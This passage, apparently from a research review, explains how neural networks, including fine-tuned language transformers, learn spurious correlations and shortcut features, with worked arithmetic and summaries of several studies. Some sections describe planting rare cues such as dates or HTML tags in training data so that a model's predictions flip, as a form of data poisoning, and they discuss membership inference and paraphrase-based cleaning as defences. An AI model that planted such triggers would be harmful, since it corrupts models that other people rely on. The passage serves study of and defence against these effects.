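A director's name in favourable film reviews is an easier case. Java, Shahid and Agarwal (2024), in *Towards Operationalizing Right to Data Protection*, note that reviews of films by Spielberg or Nolan are often overwhelmingly positive, so a model can link the name to praise. Both necessity and sufficiency are low, because changing the name doesn't change the reviewer's opinion. The link is spurious on all three accounts, at least when the task is to classify the opinion a review expresses. If the task were to predict how good an unreleased film will be, the director's name would be reasonable evidence.

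Another case is a falsehood that people repeat across the web. Suppose that nine of every ten pages that answer some question give the same wrong answer. A model that gives this answer a probability of 0.9 describes the text correctly, and it will predict new pages well because the link between question and answer holds there too. No word in the question is irrelevant, either. The model makes an error only if "the answer" means what is true rather than what people write. The working definition covers this case if we add that the model's users want the truth, because the link exists in the data as a result of people copying one another, not because the answer is right.

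### Random errors, misleading text and accidental cues

Different kinds of bad training data affect a model differently. Random label noise weakens existing links without favouring any new one. If "pizza" appears with a positive label 80% of the time, flipping 10% of all labels at random lowers that figure to 74%. Systematically misleading text repeats the same error, which creates a new link. Accidental cues can arise even when every label is right, because a rare word may happen to appear under only one label.

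Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, compared random with systematic errors. He trained small transformers on 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one corpus the errors were random, and in the other every error on a given type of problem followed the same false rule. He then divided the probability the model gave the correct solution by the total probability it gave that solution and every error the generator could have made. A model that reproduced the training frequencies would score 50%.

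When the errors were random, a model with 86 million weights preferred the correct solution in 59.0% of comparisons. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, the figure was 48.8%, or 49.3% among solutions of equal length. Larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion weights, preferred the correct solution 54% to 57% of the time with random errors and about 50% with the false rule. The models preferred the false rule more often as it became more frequent. When it supplied 60% of the solutions, they preferred it in 72% of comparisons, and when it supplied 80%, in 90%.

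These are one author's results on small models and formal mathematics, and they have exceptions. The smaller models showed no preference for correct solutions on this corpus even when the errors were random, and models did favour the correct solution (55.6%) over one differently constructed false rule. Krestnikov also withdrew his earlier explanation, that models favour whichever set of answers is shorter to describe, after his own control experiments contradicted it. The remaining results still cast doubt on the hope that training automatically filters out falsehoods, because the filtering he found was modest and mostly worked on errors that the model couldn't predict.

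### Two worlds with the same loss

There is a general reason why a low loss doesn't show that a model has learned the right links. The argument has two premises.

1. Two worlds can produce the same joint distribution of inputs and answers, although the cue causes the answer in one and not in the other.
2. The expected loss of a given model depends only on that joint distribution.

Every model therefore has the same expected loss in both worlds, so minimising the loss can't reveal which world produced the data.

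Take 1,000 reviews in the manner of Eisenstein's example, and suppose for now that the model sees only the name of the dish.

| | Positive label | Negative label |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza | 400 | 100 |
| Sushi | 100 | 400 |

In the causal world, an annotator who loves pizza and dislikes sushi assigns the labels mostly by dish. In the other world, the restaurant makes good pizza and bad sushi, and the annotator assigns the labels only by the adjectives. The best model is the same in both worlds. It gives a positive label a probability of 0.8 for pizza and 0.2 for sushi, and its average loss is 0.50, compared with 0.69 for a model that ignores the dish.

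We now replace "pizza" with "sushi" in the 500 pizza reviews, and the annotator relabels them. In the causal world, about 400 become negative, and the model predicts as well as before. In the other world, 400 are still positive, and the model's loss on these reviews rises to 1.33.

*Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) explains that two causal models with the same observational distribution give any sample the same likelihood, so a method that maximises likelihood cannot distinguish them. Next-token training maximises likelihood, because its loss is a negative log probability. A more powerful network does not solve this problem. According to *The Causal-Neural Connection* (2021), for almost any true causal process there is a neural model that matches the observed data perfectly but behaves differently under intervention.

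The premise about identical distributions has to cover the whole input, which for a real model includes the adjectives. If the adjectives fully determine the label, then with enough data the model with the lowest loss uses them and ignores the dish, so the loss does separate the two worlds. The argument still holds where the cue and the core feature always occur together, and where the core feature leaves some doubt about the label. After a lukewarm sentence like "the pizza was what we expected", knowing the dish still improves the guess, so training favours the spurious link. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, prove a trade-off of this kind for regression models, in which relying on a spurious feature can improve performance on data from the training distribution.

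Telling the worlds apart requires more than the loss on one distribution. An intervention, such as the relabelling above, can do it. Data from varied environments can also help. If a second restaurant makes good sushi and bad pizza, the combined reviews put 500 in each cell of the table, and the dish no longer predicts the label. The pizza-loving annotator would instead have produced the original table for each restaurant. A third option is a prior assumption, such as that annotators go by adjectives. *The Causal-Neural Connection* shows that assumptions about what causes what, drawn as a causal diagram, can restore the right answers under some conditions.

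### Whether pretraining supplies what is missing

One could object that this describes an untrained learner, while a pretrained language model has already been trained on text about pizza from thousands of restaurants, good and bad. It has also learned that "delicious" is praise, which acts as a prior when someone fine-tunes it on a few hundred reviews. Its training data even includes descriptions of interventions, in reports of experiments, although the model has performed none itself.

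The objection is a good one for common cues. It is weaker for a rare name, which may appear in only a few contexts even in a huge corpus, and weaker still for a myth that recurs in every kind of source. Pretraining also minimises a loss over one body of text, so the argument from identical distributions still applies to any link that holds throughout that text.

Models that take both images and text provide some direct evidence. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) started with 55,911 questions about pictures and took the 11,225 that OpenAI's GPT-4o answered wrongly. They looked for errors caused by a misleading cue, such as an open umbrella that leads a model to say "rainy" under a visibly sunny sky. To confirm each cue, they generated images with and without it, and kept the case if the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by at least 30 percentage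 points. This left 124 cases. On the original pictures, 15 broadly pretrained models scored between 15% and 38%, below the 41% expected from guessing, compared with 64% to 85% on ordinary questions from the same sources.

The scores are low partly because Yang and colleagues chose questions that a strong model had already got wrong. The 124 cases are only 0.2% of the questions they began with, though their procedure will have missed others. So the result shows that broad pretraining leaves some shortcuts in place, but not how common they are. The models they tested are also now old. Their fine-tuning result partly supports the objection. When they fine-tuned one model on varied examples of misleading cues, its accuracy on cues absent from the fine-tuning data rose from 35% to 78%.

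### The arithmetic of accident

Accidental links are a different problem, because relying on them does raise the *expected* loss. A word unrelated to the label will appear under both labels in fresh data. But training minimises the loss on a finite sample, where the word may have appeared under only one label.

With two equally common labels, the chance of this is easy to calculate. The first example containing the word can have either label. Each of the other k − 1 examples has the same label with probability 1/2, so all k agree with probability

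(1/2)^(k−1) = 2^(1−k).

Suppose that a dataset contains 10,000 such unrelated words, each in exactly k examples.

| Examples containing the word (k) | Chance that all have one label | Expected number of such words out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 4 | 2,500 |
| 5 | 1 in 16 | 625 |
| 10 | 1 in 512 | about 20 |
| 21 | about 1 in a million | 0.01 |

The one-weight classifier described earlier raised its probability from 0.50 to 0.76 after three examples with the same label. Such a learner would learn 2,500 accidental links from these words, whereas a statistician who wanted at most a 1% risk of even one false discovery would wait for 21 examples. For the same reason, Gardner and colleagues warn that ranking words only by how strongly they correlate with a label puts words that occur only once near the top. As a rule of thumb, Java and colleagues treat rare words with a strong tie to one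 label as typically spurious.

How much harm this does depends on the number of genuine cues. Suppose the dataset also contains 1,000 words that do determine the label. At k = 3, a learner that links every word with a perfect record to its label learns 3,500 links, of which 71% are accidental. At k = 10, it learns about 1,020 links, of which only 2% are accidental.

Perfect agreement is rarer when there are more labels. With three equally common labels, about 1,100 of the 10,000 words would agree at k = 3, and coincidences are far less likely if the output is one exact token out of tens of thousands. But a text also has a topic, a tone and a language, each of which can take only a few values. There are also many more possible cues than words in the vocabulary, since phrases, formats and combinations of words can be cues too.

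Unlike with biased annotators, extra data helps here if it contains the rare word. A learner could also reduce the risk by requiring 21 examples before using any cue, but it would then miss every true fact that appears fewer than 21 times.

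## Spurious correlations learned from a handful of examples

A rare cue can easily appear with only one label by accident, but this does harm only if a network can learn the association from so few examples. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri, 2022) tested this on image classifiers and found that one to three examples are enough if the cue is strong.

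Earlier research had mostly studied correlations that run through a whole dataset, such as waterbirds nearly always appearing next to water in photographs. Yang and colleagues give an example of a rare correlation, in which a training set contains a picture of Tony Blair against a pink background. A classifier trained on it gave every picture with a pink background a higher probability of showing Tony Blair.

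### One to three marked images

The experiment used three standard datasets with ten classes each. MNIST contains handwritten digits and Fashion contains pictures of clothes, with 60,000 training images in each. CIFAR10 contains 50,000 small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. The team chose a target class, such as the digit zero, and added a fixed pattern to 0, 1, 3, 5, 10, 20, 100 or more of its training images. They did not change the labels, so every training image was still labelled correctly.

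They tried seven patterns. Three were small patches of increasing strength, and one imitated the shape of the digit one. The other three were fields of random noise covering the whole image, with pixel values of up to 0.25, 0.5 and 1, where 1 is full brightness. They drew each noise field once and used the same one on every marked image.

To measure what a network had learned, they added the pattern to test images and compared its predictions with and without it. The spurious score is the fraction of test images for which

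p(target class | image with pattern) − p(target class | image) > ε.

The threshold ε is one divided by the number of classes, here 0.1. A test image therefore counts if, for example, the pattern raises the probability of "zero" from 0.05 to 0.16, even if the network still gives the right answer.

For the strongest noise field, the score rose significantly between zero and three marked images on all three datasets and for both reported target classes. Each result is an average over five networks trained from different random starting points. The noise is easy to see because it covers a digit with static that reaches full brightness. Weaker patterns generally gave lower scores.

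The networks trained for 70 passes over the data, so one marked image gave 70 exposures and three gave 210. This one-example result is therefore not comparable with the one-exposure result from OLMo's pretraining.

Accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changed, so a developer who checked only that figure would have had no reason to suspect a problem. Across all the networks, including those trained with thousands of marked images, it stayed between 97.6% and 98.3% on MNIST, 85.9% and 90.3% on Fashion, and 87.6% and 89.3% on CIFAR10.

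The team also measured accuracy on test images from the other classes after adding the pattern to them. The strong noise lowered this accuracy even in networks that had never trained on it, because it makes the images harder to recognise. Accuracy dropped further at around 10 to 100 marked training images. The paper gives this range as 0.001% to 0.01% of the training data, but the counts work out to larger, though still tiny, shares of 0.017% to 0.17% on MNIST and Fashion and 0.02% to 0.2% on CIFAR10. A loss of accuracy took more marked images than the 1 to 3 needed for a shift in probability, just as a stricter test required more exposures in the counts for facts.

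When few images were marked, membership inference attacks were also generally more accurate on those images than on others. In such an attack, an attacker uses a network's outputs to guess whether a given image was in its training set. The Tony Blair example carries the same privacy risk, because a rare cue in the outputs can reveal that a particular picture was in the data.

### Which patterns and networks

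The type of network mattered a lot for small patches. Only multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, learned the strongest small patch from fewer than 100 marked images. A convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters, needed slightly more. Two deeper convolutional networks, ResNet and VGG16, didn't learn the small patches at all.

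Network size did not explain the difference. VGG16, with 134 million weights, was slightly less affected than ResNets with under 2 million. Networks trained with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's steps, were slightly more susceptible than those trained with plain gradient descent.

### Autumn, dim light and grass

Artificial noise may be easier to learn than anything in a real photograph, so Yang and colleagues ran a second experiment on NICO++, a dataset that labels each picture with both an object and a context, such as autumn, dim light or grass. They removed every training picture with a chosen context, then put back a few that all showed the same kind of object, so that, for example, the only autumn pictures were of aeroplanes. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet for 20 passes through the remaining pictures and counted how many other objects in autumn scenes it classified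 as aeroplanes.

Ten pictures significantly increased such errors in five of nine trials. At a 5% significance threshold, chance alone would produce an average of about 0.5 positive results in nine trials, so the finding is unlikely to be luck. In a further trial with bicycles on grass, the effect appeared at twenty pictures. The paper says that ten pictures are less than 0.02% of the training data, but the training set had about 39,000 pictures before the removals, so the share was at least about 0.026%.

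This result is closer to practice than the one with noise fields, but it is weaker, since ten examples had no significant effect in four of nine trials. The design also ensured that no other object appeared in the chosen context, whereas in an ordinary collection of photographs, autumn leaves appear behind many kinds of object.

### Why the effect can jump at a share of zero

Yang and colleagues explain the sharp rise with a linear regression that predicts an example's label from an input with two parts. Half of the examples are labeled +1 and half −1. The first part of the input contains the core feature, which points one way for +1 and the opposite way for −1. The second part contains only random noise, except in a small share s of all examples, where it also contains the cue. These examples are all labeled +1.

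Let m be the length of the cue, meaning how far it shifts the input, and let σ² be the variance of the noise in the cue's part. The cue's signal-to-noise ratio is then

R = m² / σ².

If s is small, solving the regression shows that adding the cue to an input raises the predicted value by about

D = D_max × sR / (1 + sR).

The ceiling is D_max = v / (v + c²), where c is the length of the core feature and v is the variance of the noise around it. (The formula printed in the paper has the cue's length where the core feature's length belongs in part of the denominator. The equations in its proof lead to the version here.)

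The effect thus depends on the product of the cue's share and its signal-to-noise ratio, and reaches half its ceiling when that product is 1. The percentages below, calculated from the formula, show how much of the ceiling the effect reaches with different numbers of marked examples out of 60,000.

| Marked examples | R = 100 | R = 10,000 | R = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 14% | 94% |
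| 10 | 1.6% | 63% | 99% |
| 100 | 14% | 94% | 99.9% |

A hundred examples have a modest effect when the ratio is low, but when it is very high, the first example produces nearly all of the effect. Yang and colleagues call this a phase transition at a share of zero, though strictly it is a steep slope that becomes a true jump only if the noise is zero. A patch in the corner of an MNIST image comes close to that case because the corner is otherwise blank.

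The ceiling depends on how well the core feature predicts the label. If the core feature is free of noise, v is zero and the cue has no effect, because the regression can already predict every label without it. The less certain the label is from the core feature alone, the more a rare cue can add to the prediction. In a lukewarm review, for example, the name of the dish can add more.

Yang and colleagues don't claim the analysis carries over to neural networks. The analysis describes the best linear fit to unlimited data, while a real network trains on a finite sample and stops before reaching an optimum. The formula includes the cue's share but not its count, so we can't use it to tell which of the two a network responds to.

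### Weight decay, noise, clipping and deletion

Two remedies lower the cue's ratio in the linear model. The first is weight decay, which adds a penalty on large weights to the loss. A penalty of strength λ has the same effect on the learned weights as adding λ to the noise variance, so the ratio falls to m² / (σ² + λ). The second is adding random noise to the training inputs. The drawback of both is that they also blur the core feature, which raises the ceiling D_max.

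Both methods partly worked in the networks. On average across runs with 1 to 100 marked images, the right amount of either one lowered the spurious score and raised accuracy on marked test images, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary ones. Gradient clipping, which limits the size of each training step, reduced the correlation only when it also lowered accuracy, and no method removed the correlation completely.

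Deleting the marked images after training didn't help either, as the spurious scores stayed about as high as before. Yang and colleagues tried two methods, both using the exact list of images to remove. One continued training for another 70 passes without them. The other used influence functions, which estimate how the weights would have differed if the images had never been in the training data.

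The failure of continued training makes sense because images without the pattern contain no counterexamples, and a network that already fits them well receives only small updates from them. Training on unrelated text did erode the new facts in OLMo, possibly because that model was still in the middle of pretraining and receiving large updates.

Differential privacy, which adds noise during training, can provably limit the effect of any small group of examples, but Yang and colleagues point out that it may significantly reduce accuracy.

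### From images to text

None of these networks was a transformer or processed text, and Yang and colleagues warn that their results may not generalise beyond image classification. *LoRA Users Beware* (Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports a dramatic result in language transformers, but its experiment answers a different question, so it is not a replication.

The experiment concerns LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, a cheap form of fine-tuning. LoRA freezes the model's existing weights and trains a small set of added ones. If W is a frozen matrix with d rows and d columns, the fine-tuned model uses

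W + BA,

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d columns. The number r is called the rank. With d = 1,000, a rank of 1 adds 2,000 trainable weights and a rank of 64 adds 128,000, compared with a million in W itself.

Mateos Salles and colleagues inserted dates, country names or HTML tags into the training examples of one class. For their main result, they put a single date, such as "2014-09-25", at a random place in IMDB film reviews and fine-tuned with a rank of 64. They count the date as one token, though most models would split it into several. They then inserted a date into all 25,000 test reviews. The model trained with dates in class 0 put 24,686 of these reviews in class 0, and the model trained with dates in class 1 put 24,488 in class 1. The base model split the same reviews 14,003 to 10,997.

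This shows that one small cue in a long review can override everything else in it. It doesn't show that a few examples suffice, because all 12,500 IMDB training reviews in the chosen class, half the training set, contained a date. (The table's caption says that all training samples did, but the method and the published code add dates to only one class, and a date in every review would give no information about the label.)

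The smallest nonzero share the study tested was a quarter of one class. On IMDB, that is 3,125 reviews, or 12.5% of the training data, which is about a thousand times as many examples as the three marked digits. The study therefore can't show how few examples are enough to produce the effect.

### What the lower shares show

For the lower shares, Mateos Salles and colleagues report the gap between accuracy on a clean test set and accuracy on one marked like the training data, where the tokens indicate the right answer. They call this gap "accuracy degradation", but a positive gap means that the model did better with the tokens than without them.

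The gaps look small until one works out how large they could be. The accuracy is balanced, meaning that it is the average of the accuracies in each class. If there are K classes and a fraction p of one class carries tokens, then

gap = p × E / K,

where E is the token's effect, the difference it makes to the percentage of that class's examples that the model gets right. With tokens in half of one class, the largest possible gap is 25 points on IMDB, which has two classes, and about 10 points on CommonsenseQA, a set of questions with five possible answers.

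The next table applies this formula to results from runs where tokens were inserted into half of one class's examples. The inserted tokens amounted to 10% of each marked text's length, which the paper calls aggressive injection.

| Model and dataset | Gap, rank 1 | Gap, rank 64 | Token effect, rank 1 | Token effect, rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snowflake Arctic, 22 million weights, IMDB | 20.14 | 6.97 | 81 points | 28 points |
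| Snowflake Arctic, 335 million, IMDB | 11.61 | 4.02 | 46 points | 16 points |
| OpenELM, 3 billion, IMDB | 8.64 | 1.19 | 35 points | 5 points |
| LLaMA 3, 8 billion, IMDB | 0.95 | 0.85 | 4 points | 3 points |
| Snowflake Arctic, 22 million, CommonsenseQA | 9.49 | 9.96 | 95 points | 100 points |
| LLaMA 3, 8 billion, CommonsenseQA | 3.45 | 2.98 | 35 points | 30 points |

On CommonsenseQA, the smallest model chose the marked answer when the tokens were present and almost never when they were absent, even though half of the training examples with that answer had no tokens. The model had learned to associate the absence of tokens with the other answers.

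The effect of rank is harder to interpret. With aggressive injection on IMDB, a higher rank narrowed the gap, and Mateos Salles and colleagues conclude that larger adapters learn to use more meaningful features. But with a single token per text, the gap generally grew with rank. *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts* (Mateos Salles, 2026), a thesis that extends the study, repeats both findings.

The gap may have narrowed simply because the classifier was better. The tokens can raise accuracy only on reviews that the model would otherwise get wrong, so the gap can shrink as the classifier improves, even if a misleading token would still flip its prediction. The smallest model's gap at rank 1 fell from 20.14 points after 500 training steps to 5.27 after 30,000, which suggests that much of the original gap came from too little training. Inserting the tokens into reviews of the other class would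 distinguish the two explanations. The headline experiment did this, but the comparison of ranks did not.

The effect also occurs without LoRA. When the team fine-tuned all the weights of the 3-billion-weight OpenELM model, the gap was 14.79 points, larger than at any LoRA rank in the table. A much larger model, a Mistral with 24 billion weights, had a gap of 12.26 points on IMDB, which corresponds to a token effect of about 49 points. The training objective may matter more than size. In his thesis, Mateos Salles finds that CLIP-style models, which learn to match images with captions, resisted planted visual cues during LoRA fine-tuning. Cues planted in the prompt also failed to produce consistent shortcuts in models that generate text from images.

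### Removing the tokens, and a hint about small counts

Mateos Salles and colleagues also tested whether cleaning the text beforehand would help. Grammar correctors left roughly 70% to 95% of the inserted names and numbers in place. Paraphrasing with a language model removed more, and in one experiment on short film reviews it cut the success rate of manipulation from 50.1% to 18.8%. Names were harder to remove because a paraphrasing model can work them into the sentence, as when one turned "effective but too-tepid biopic Argentina" into a comment on a film about Argentina. Where more than 75% of the inserted tokens survived, manipulation succeeded 62% to 85% of the time.

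The remaining 18.8% may be mostly ordinary error. The classifier, DistilBERT, got about 20% of the reviews wrong even when it was trained and tested on clean text. The success rate also barely changed with the share of tokens that survived. After paraphrasing by one model, the rate was 18.9% when 3.1% of HTML tags survived and 18.1% when 20.9% of country names did.

If this reading is right, more than a hundred training reviews that still contained a cue had no visible effect on the classifier's predictions. That is the closest the study comes to testing small numbers of examples in text, and it doesn't support the idea that three would be enough. But the cues varied from review to review, and the test counted changed predictions, not shifts in probability, so it could have missed a weaker association.

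The team also proposes using attention entropy to detect reliance on a token. Attention determines how much each token in a transformer draws on the others, and its entropy measures how widely it is spread. In an example from the smallest model, entropy was 6.90 for a marked review and 7.60 for an unmarked one. The team suggests investigating a dataset if one class's entropy is consistently below 95% of the other's. However, longer texts can have higher entropy, and the unmarked review was also longer, so the threshold needs a test that controls for length.

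### What makes a cue learnable from few examples

The evidence is clearest for the strength of a cue. In the one-weight classifier, the cue's value affects both the update and the prediction, so the effect of the first example grows with the square of the cue's strength. On CIFAR10, the weakest patch changed an image by an average distance of 0.84, and the strongest noise field by 23.20. By this rule, a linear learner would gain as much from one image with the noise field as from about 760 with the patch. In the networks, larger patterns also generally produced higher spurious scores. Across the seven patterns, the correlation between size and average score was 0.91 on MNIST, 0.84 on Fashion and 0.98 on CIFAR10.

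The signal-to-noise ratio also depends on how distinctive the cue is. A mark in a corner that is normally blank stands out more than the same mark in a busy part of a photograph. The same may be true of text. When the 335-million-weight model trained at rank 1 with one token in half of the marked class's reviews, the gap was 4.21 points for dates, but only 0.67 for country names and 0.74 for HTML tags. Film reviews seldom contain dates in the format used, but they do mention countries, and the IMDB files contain many line-break tags. Mateos Salles and colleagues conclude that the type of token doesn't matter, which holds for their heavier injections but not for this one. At rank 64 the difference between token types was much smaller, so distinctiveness may mainly affect how soon a model learns the cue.

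In both studies, every marked training example had the same label, so neither tested the effect of a less consistent cue. The one-weight classifier suggests that consistency matters a lot when there are few examples, because a single contrary example undid most of the gain from three.

A cue can be perfectly consistent in this way only if it is absent from the other classes. Yang and colleagues created that condition in the autumn experiment by deleting all the other autumn pictures. The noise fields needed no deletions, because no natural image contains the same static. A rare name in a text corpus can also meet both conditions by accident. A name is a small part of a long text, and these experiments did not measure how strong a cue it would be, but the main result with dates shows that such a small part can almost completely determine a transformer's answer.

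## Which of several predictive features a model comes to rely on

In the experiments on planted cues, the models could have relied on core features alone, namely the shapes of the marked digits and the opinions in the film reviews that contained dates, but they learned the cues as well. When two features both predict the answer, how much a model relies on each depends partly on how often that feature predicts correctly and partly on how easily the network can extract it from the input.

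### Predictive and available features

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity from its availability. Predictivity is the fraction of examples in which the feature indicates the right label, so a background that matches the animal in nine pictures out of ten has a predictivity of 0.9. Availability covers whatever makes a network more likely to use the feature than its predictivity alone would justify. Hermann and colleagues varied availability by enlarging or repeating a feature, or by applying nonlinear transformations to it that the network had to undo. Simplicity bias is the tendency of networks trained by gradient descent to learn easy features first, and sometimes to rely on little else.

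One study trained networks on 3,200 artificial examples containing a core feature with a predictivity of 0.9 and a less predictive cue. The cue carried extra information, so the best possible classifier would also use it to some extent, and only reliance beyond that level counted as bias. When the cue was amplified enough, networks relied on it more than on the core feature. Deeper networks were more biased. Linear models showed little bias, but adding a single hidden layer of nonlinear units produced it.

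The same thing happened with simple pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label. A ResNet-18 favoured the larger shape even when its colour was less predictive. This may help explain why image classifiers rely on backgrounds, which usually fill more of a picture than the object does.

A feature's availability and its correlation with the label are hard to separate in practice. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's measured availability rose with its correlation with the label. The measure also missed a second shortcut in a dataset of bird pictures, because the network learned that shortcut later than the first.

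### An easy cue and a perfect feature

Adding a second weight to the one-weight classifier from earlier is enough to show how an easy cue delays the learning of a better feature. The label is +1 or −1, and the core feature always equals it. The cue is +2 or −2, and its sign matches the label in 90% of examples. The cue's larger magnitude makes it more available. Both weights start at zero, the learning rate is 1, and each step averages the gradient over all the examples.

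Let u be the amount that the core feature adds to the score of the right label. Let v be the amount that the cue adds when it is right and subtracts when it is wrong. The probability of the right label is then

1 / (1 + e^(−(u + v))) if the cue is right, and

1 / (1 + e^(−(u − v))) if it is wrong.

Let E₁ and E₂ be one minus these two probabilities, which are the model's errors on the two kinds of example. Each step changes the contributions by

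change in u = 0.9 E₁ + 0.1 E₂

change in v = 4 × (0.9 E₁ − 0.1 E₂).

As in the one-weight classifier, the cue's effect grows with the square of its size, here 4.

| Steps taken | u (core) | v (cue) | Probability of right label, cue right | Probability of right label, cue wrong | Next gain in u | Next gain in u if there were no cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
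| 1 | 0.50 | 1.60 | 0.89 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.69 | 0.91 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 1.69 | 0.93 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 1.54 | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

After one step, the cue contributes more than three times as much as the core feature, and the model classifies 90% of the examples correctly. Error drives learning, and most of it is now gone, so the core feature's next gain is 0.17 instead of the 0.38 it would have been without the cue. The counterexamples still have large errors, but they make up only a tenth of the data. The model first classifies them correctly after the ninth step, whereas without the cue it would have classified every example correctly after the first.

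The model takes longer to get the counterexamples right when the cue is more reliable. It needs more than a hundred steps if the cue is right in 99% of examples. If the cue is right in every training example, v stays four times as large as u however long training lasts, and the model will get any later example wrong if the cue is wrong there.

In the 90% case, the core feature eventually outweighs the cue. The cue's contribution settles at about 1.1, while the core feature's grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, to about 6.4 after a thousand steps and 13.3 after a million. This outcome depends on the classifier being linear and receiving the core feature as an input. A deep network has to construct a difficult feature in its earlier layers, using the small gradient that remains once it has learned the easy cue.

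### Why a cue can persist when the core feature is perfect

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2021) identifies two mechanisms that lead classifiers to rely on a cue even when the core feature is always right and easy to use. Both follow from an imbalance between the examples that fit the cue and the counterexamples.

They call the first a statistical skew, which is the kind in the example above. If the cue has size B and is right with probability p, the first gradient step changes its weight in proportion to (2p − 1)B. This is zero for an uninformative cue and largest for a perfect one. Later steps can correct the weight, but extremely slowly, because the gradients have shrunk by then.

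Nagarajan and colleagues took a set of images in which a cue predicted the label correctly half the time, then duplicated the images where it was right until they outnumbered the others ten to one. The copies contained no new information, but networks trained on the enlarged set relied more on the cue. The same could happen with text if a corpus contains many copies of a document in which a cue is right, because each copy adds an example that supports the cue and no counterexample.

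The second mechanism, a geometric skew, operates even if training continues forever. Under some conditions, gradient descent on a linear classifier approaches the solution that separates all the examples by a fixed margin with the smallest weights. Nagarajan and colleagues observed that larger sets of images need larger weights to separate, perhaps because they include more difficult cases. Few examples contradict the cue, so small weights on the core feature are enough to separate those examples. Using the cue for the majority and the core feature mainly for the exceptions therefore takes smaller weights than using the core feature for everything.

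The team proves that, for a cue of size 1, this solution gives the cue a weight that approaches 1 as the skew becomes extreme and 0 as the skew disappears. At a weight of 1, reversing the cue changes an example's margin from +1 to −1, so the classifier gets it wrong. The theorem covers only linear classifiers, but the team found similar failures in deep networks. When they added coloured lines to CIFAR10 photographs and broke the link between colour and label at test time, a ResNet's accuracy fell by about 10%.

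### Early separation, and what remains in the representation

If a network learns the cue first, its early outputs should reveal which training examples are counterexamples. Yang, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, prove this for two-layer networks. In the first steps, the contributions of the cue and the core feature to the output are in the ratio

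(cue strength)² × (n₁ − n₂) : (core strength)² × n,

where n is the number of examples in a class, n₁ is the number of those with the cue, and n₂ is the number of examples with the cue in the other class. Suppose that each class has 500 examples, that the cue appears in 450 of one class and 50 of the other, and that it is twice as strong as the core feature. The ratio is then 1,600 to 500, or 3.2 to 1, the same as after the first step in the logistic example.

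The model's output moves towards the right label faster for examples that fit the cue than for counterexamples, so the two groups separate. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with images of coloured digits, where most examples of each digit share one colour. For the first two passes through the data, a small convolutional network's output depended almost entirely on colour.

A second theorem concerns the relative noise of the two features. If the cue's noise-to-strength ratio is a tenth of the core feature's, the core feature contributes at most about 0.14 to the output for majority examples, on a scale where the label is 1. This bound applies at one point early in training, in large datasets with few counterexamples, and may not hold for networks trained longer.

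*Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) studied longer training and found that the two phases aren't always separate. The inputs were strings of +1s and −1s, and both features were rules about these strings. In one version, the core feature was the product of ten entries and the cue was the product of four others, and the two agreed 90% of the time. The network learned the cue first. In another version, each rule was built up from simple terms to complex ones, and the network learned both rules at the same time. Methods that use the network's early mistakes to identify counterexamples can fail completely in such cases.

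The network learned the core feature more slowly when the cue was simpler or more reliable, as in the logistic example. The delay changed little until the cue's reliability passed a threshold, then rose sharply. With unlimited fresh data, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly even when the cue was right 99% of the time. With limited data, slower learning also meant worse final performance. The network kept the cue even after it had learned the core feature, and different groups of neurons handled the cue and the core feature.

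A network's answers therefore may not show which features it has learned. To check, researchers freeze every layer except the last, then train a new last layer on data in which the cue predicts nothing. Qiu and colleagues cite earlier studies that found core features in the internal representations of networks trained in the ordinary way, as long as the cue was sometimes wrong. In their own experiments, retraining helped mostly by lowering the last layer's weights on the neurons that represent the cue. A network that fails on counterexamples may have learned the core feature but given it too little weight.

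### Sentence patterns that stand in for meaning

A sentence's grammatical pattern can compete with its meaning. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) created 21,606 fine-tuning examples from facts linked to Wikipedia, such as the country a place belongs to. They gave each kind of fact its own pattern, a fixed sequence of parts of speech. They kept the wording neutral so that it didn't reveal the subject area. For example, a place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" its country.

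They fine-tuned OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion weights and measured how often the models gave the right entity when the wording changed. They then repeated the tests with sentence patterns from a different subject area. The table gives accuracy for the smallest and largest models.

| Change to the sentence | 1 billion, own pattern | 1 billion, other area's pattern | 13 billion, own pattern | 13 billion, other area's pattern |
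|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 42% | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 91% | 40% | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 90% | 41% | 93% | 56% |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 24% | 25% | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with a new pattern | 53% | 44% | 84% | 50% |

Replacing key words with their antonyms barely affected accuracy, although it changed the sentence's meaning. Putting the same fact into a pattern from another subject area cut accuracy by more than half. If the models had only memorised which entities go together, changing the pattern shouldn't have affected accuracy. The 13-billion-parameter model handled paraphrases much better than the smallest one, but only within the original subject area.

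Shaib and colleagues conclude that syntax can override meaning. But accuracy was very low on the sentences with random words, even though they also keep the sequence of parts of speech. The models must have needed something besides the grammatical pattern, perhaps the words that the synonym and antonym versions left unchanged.

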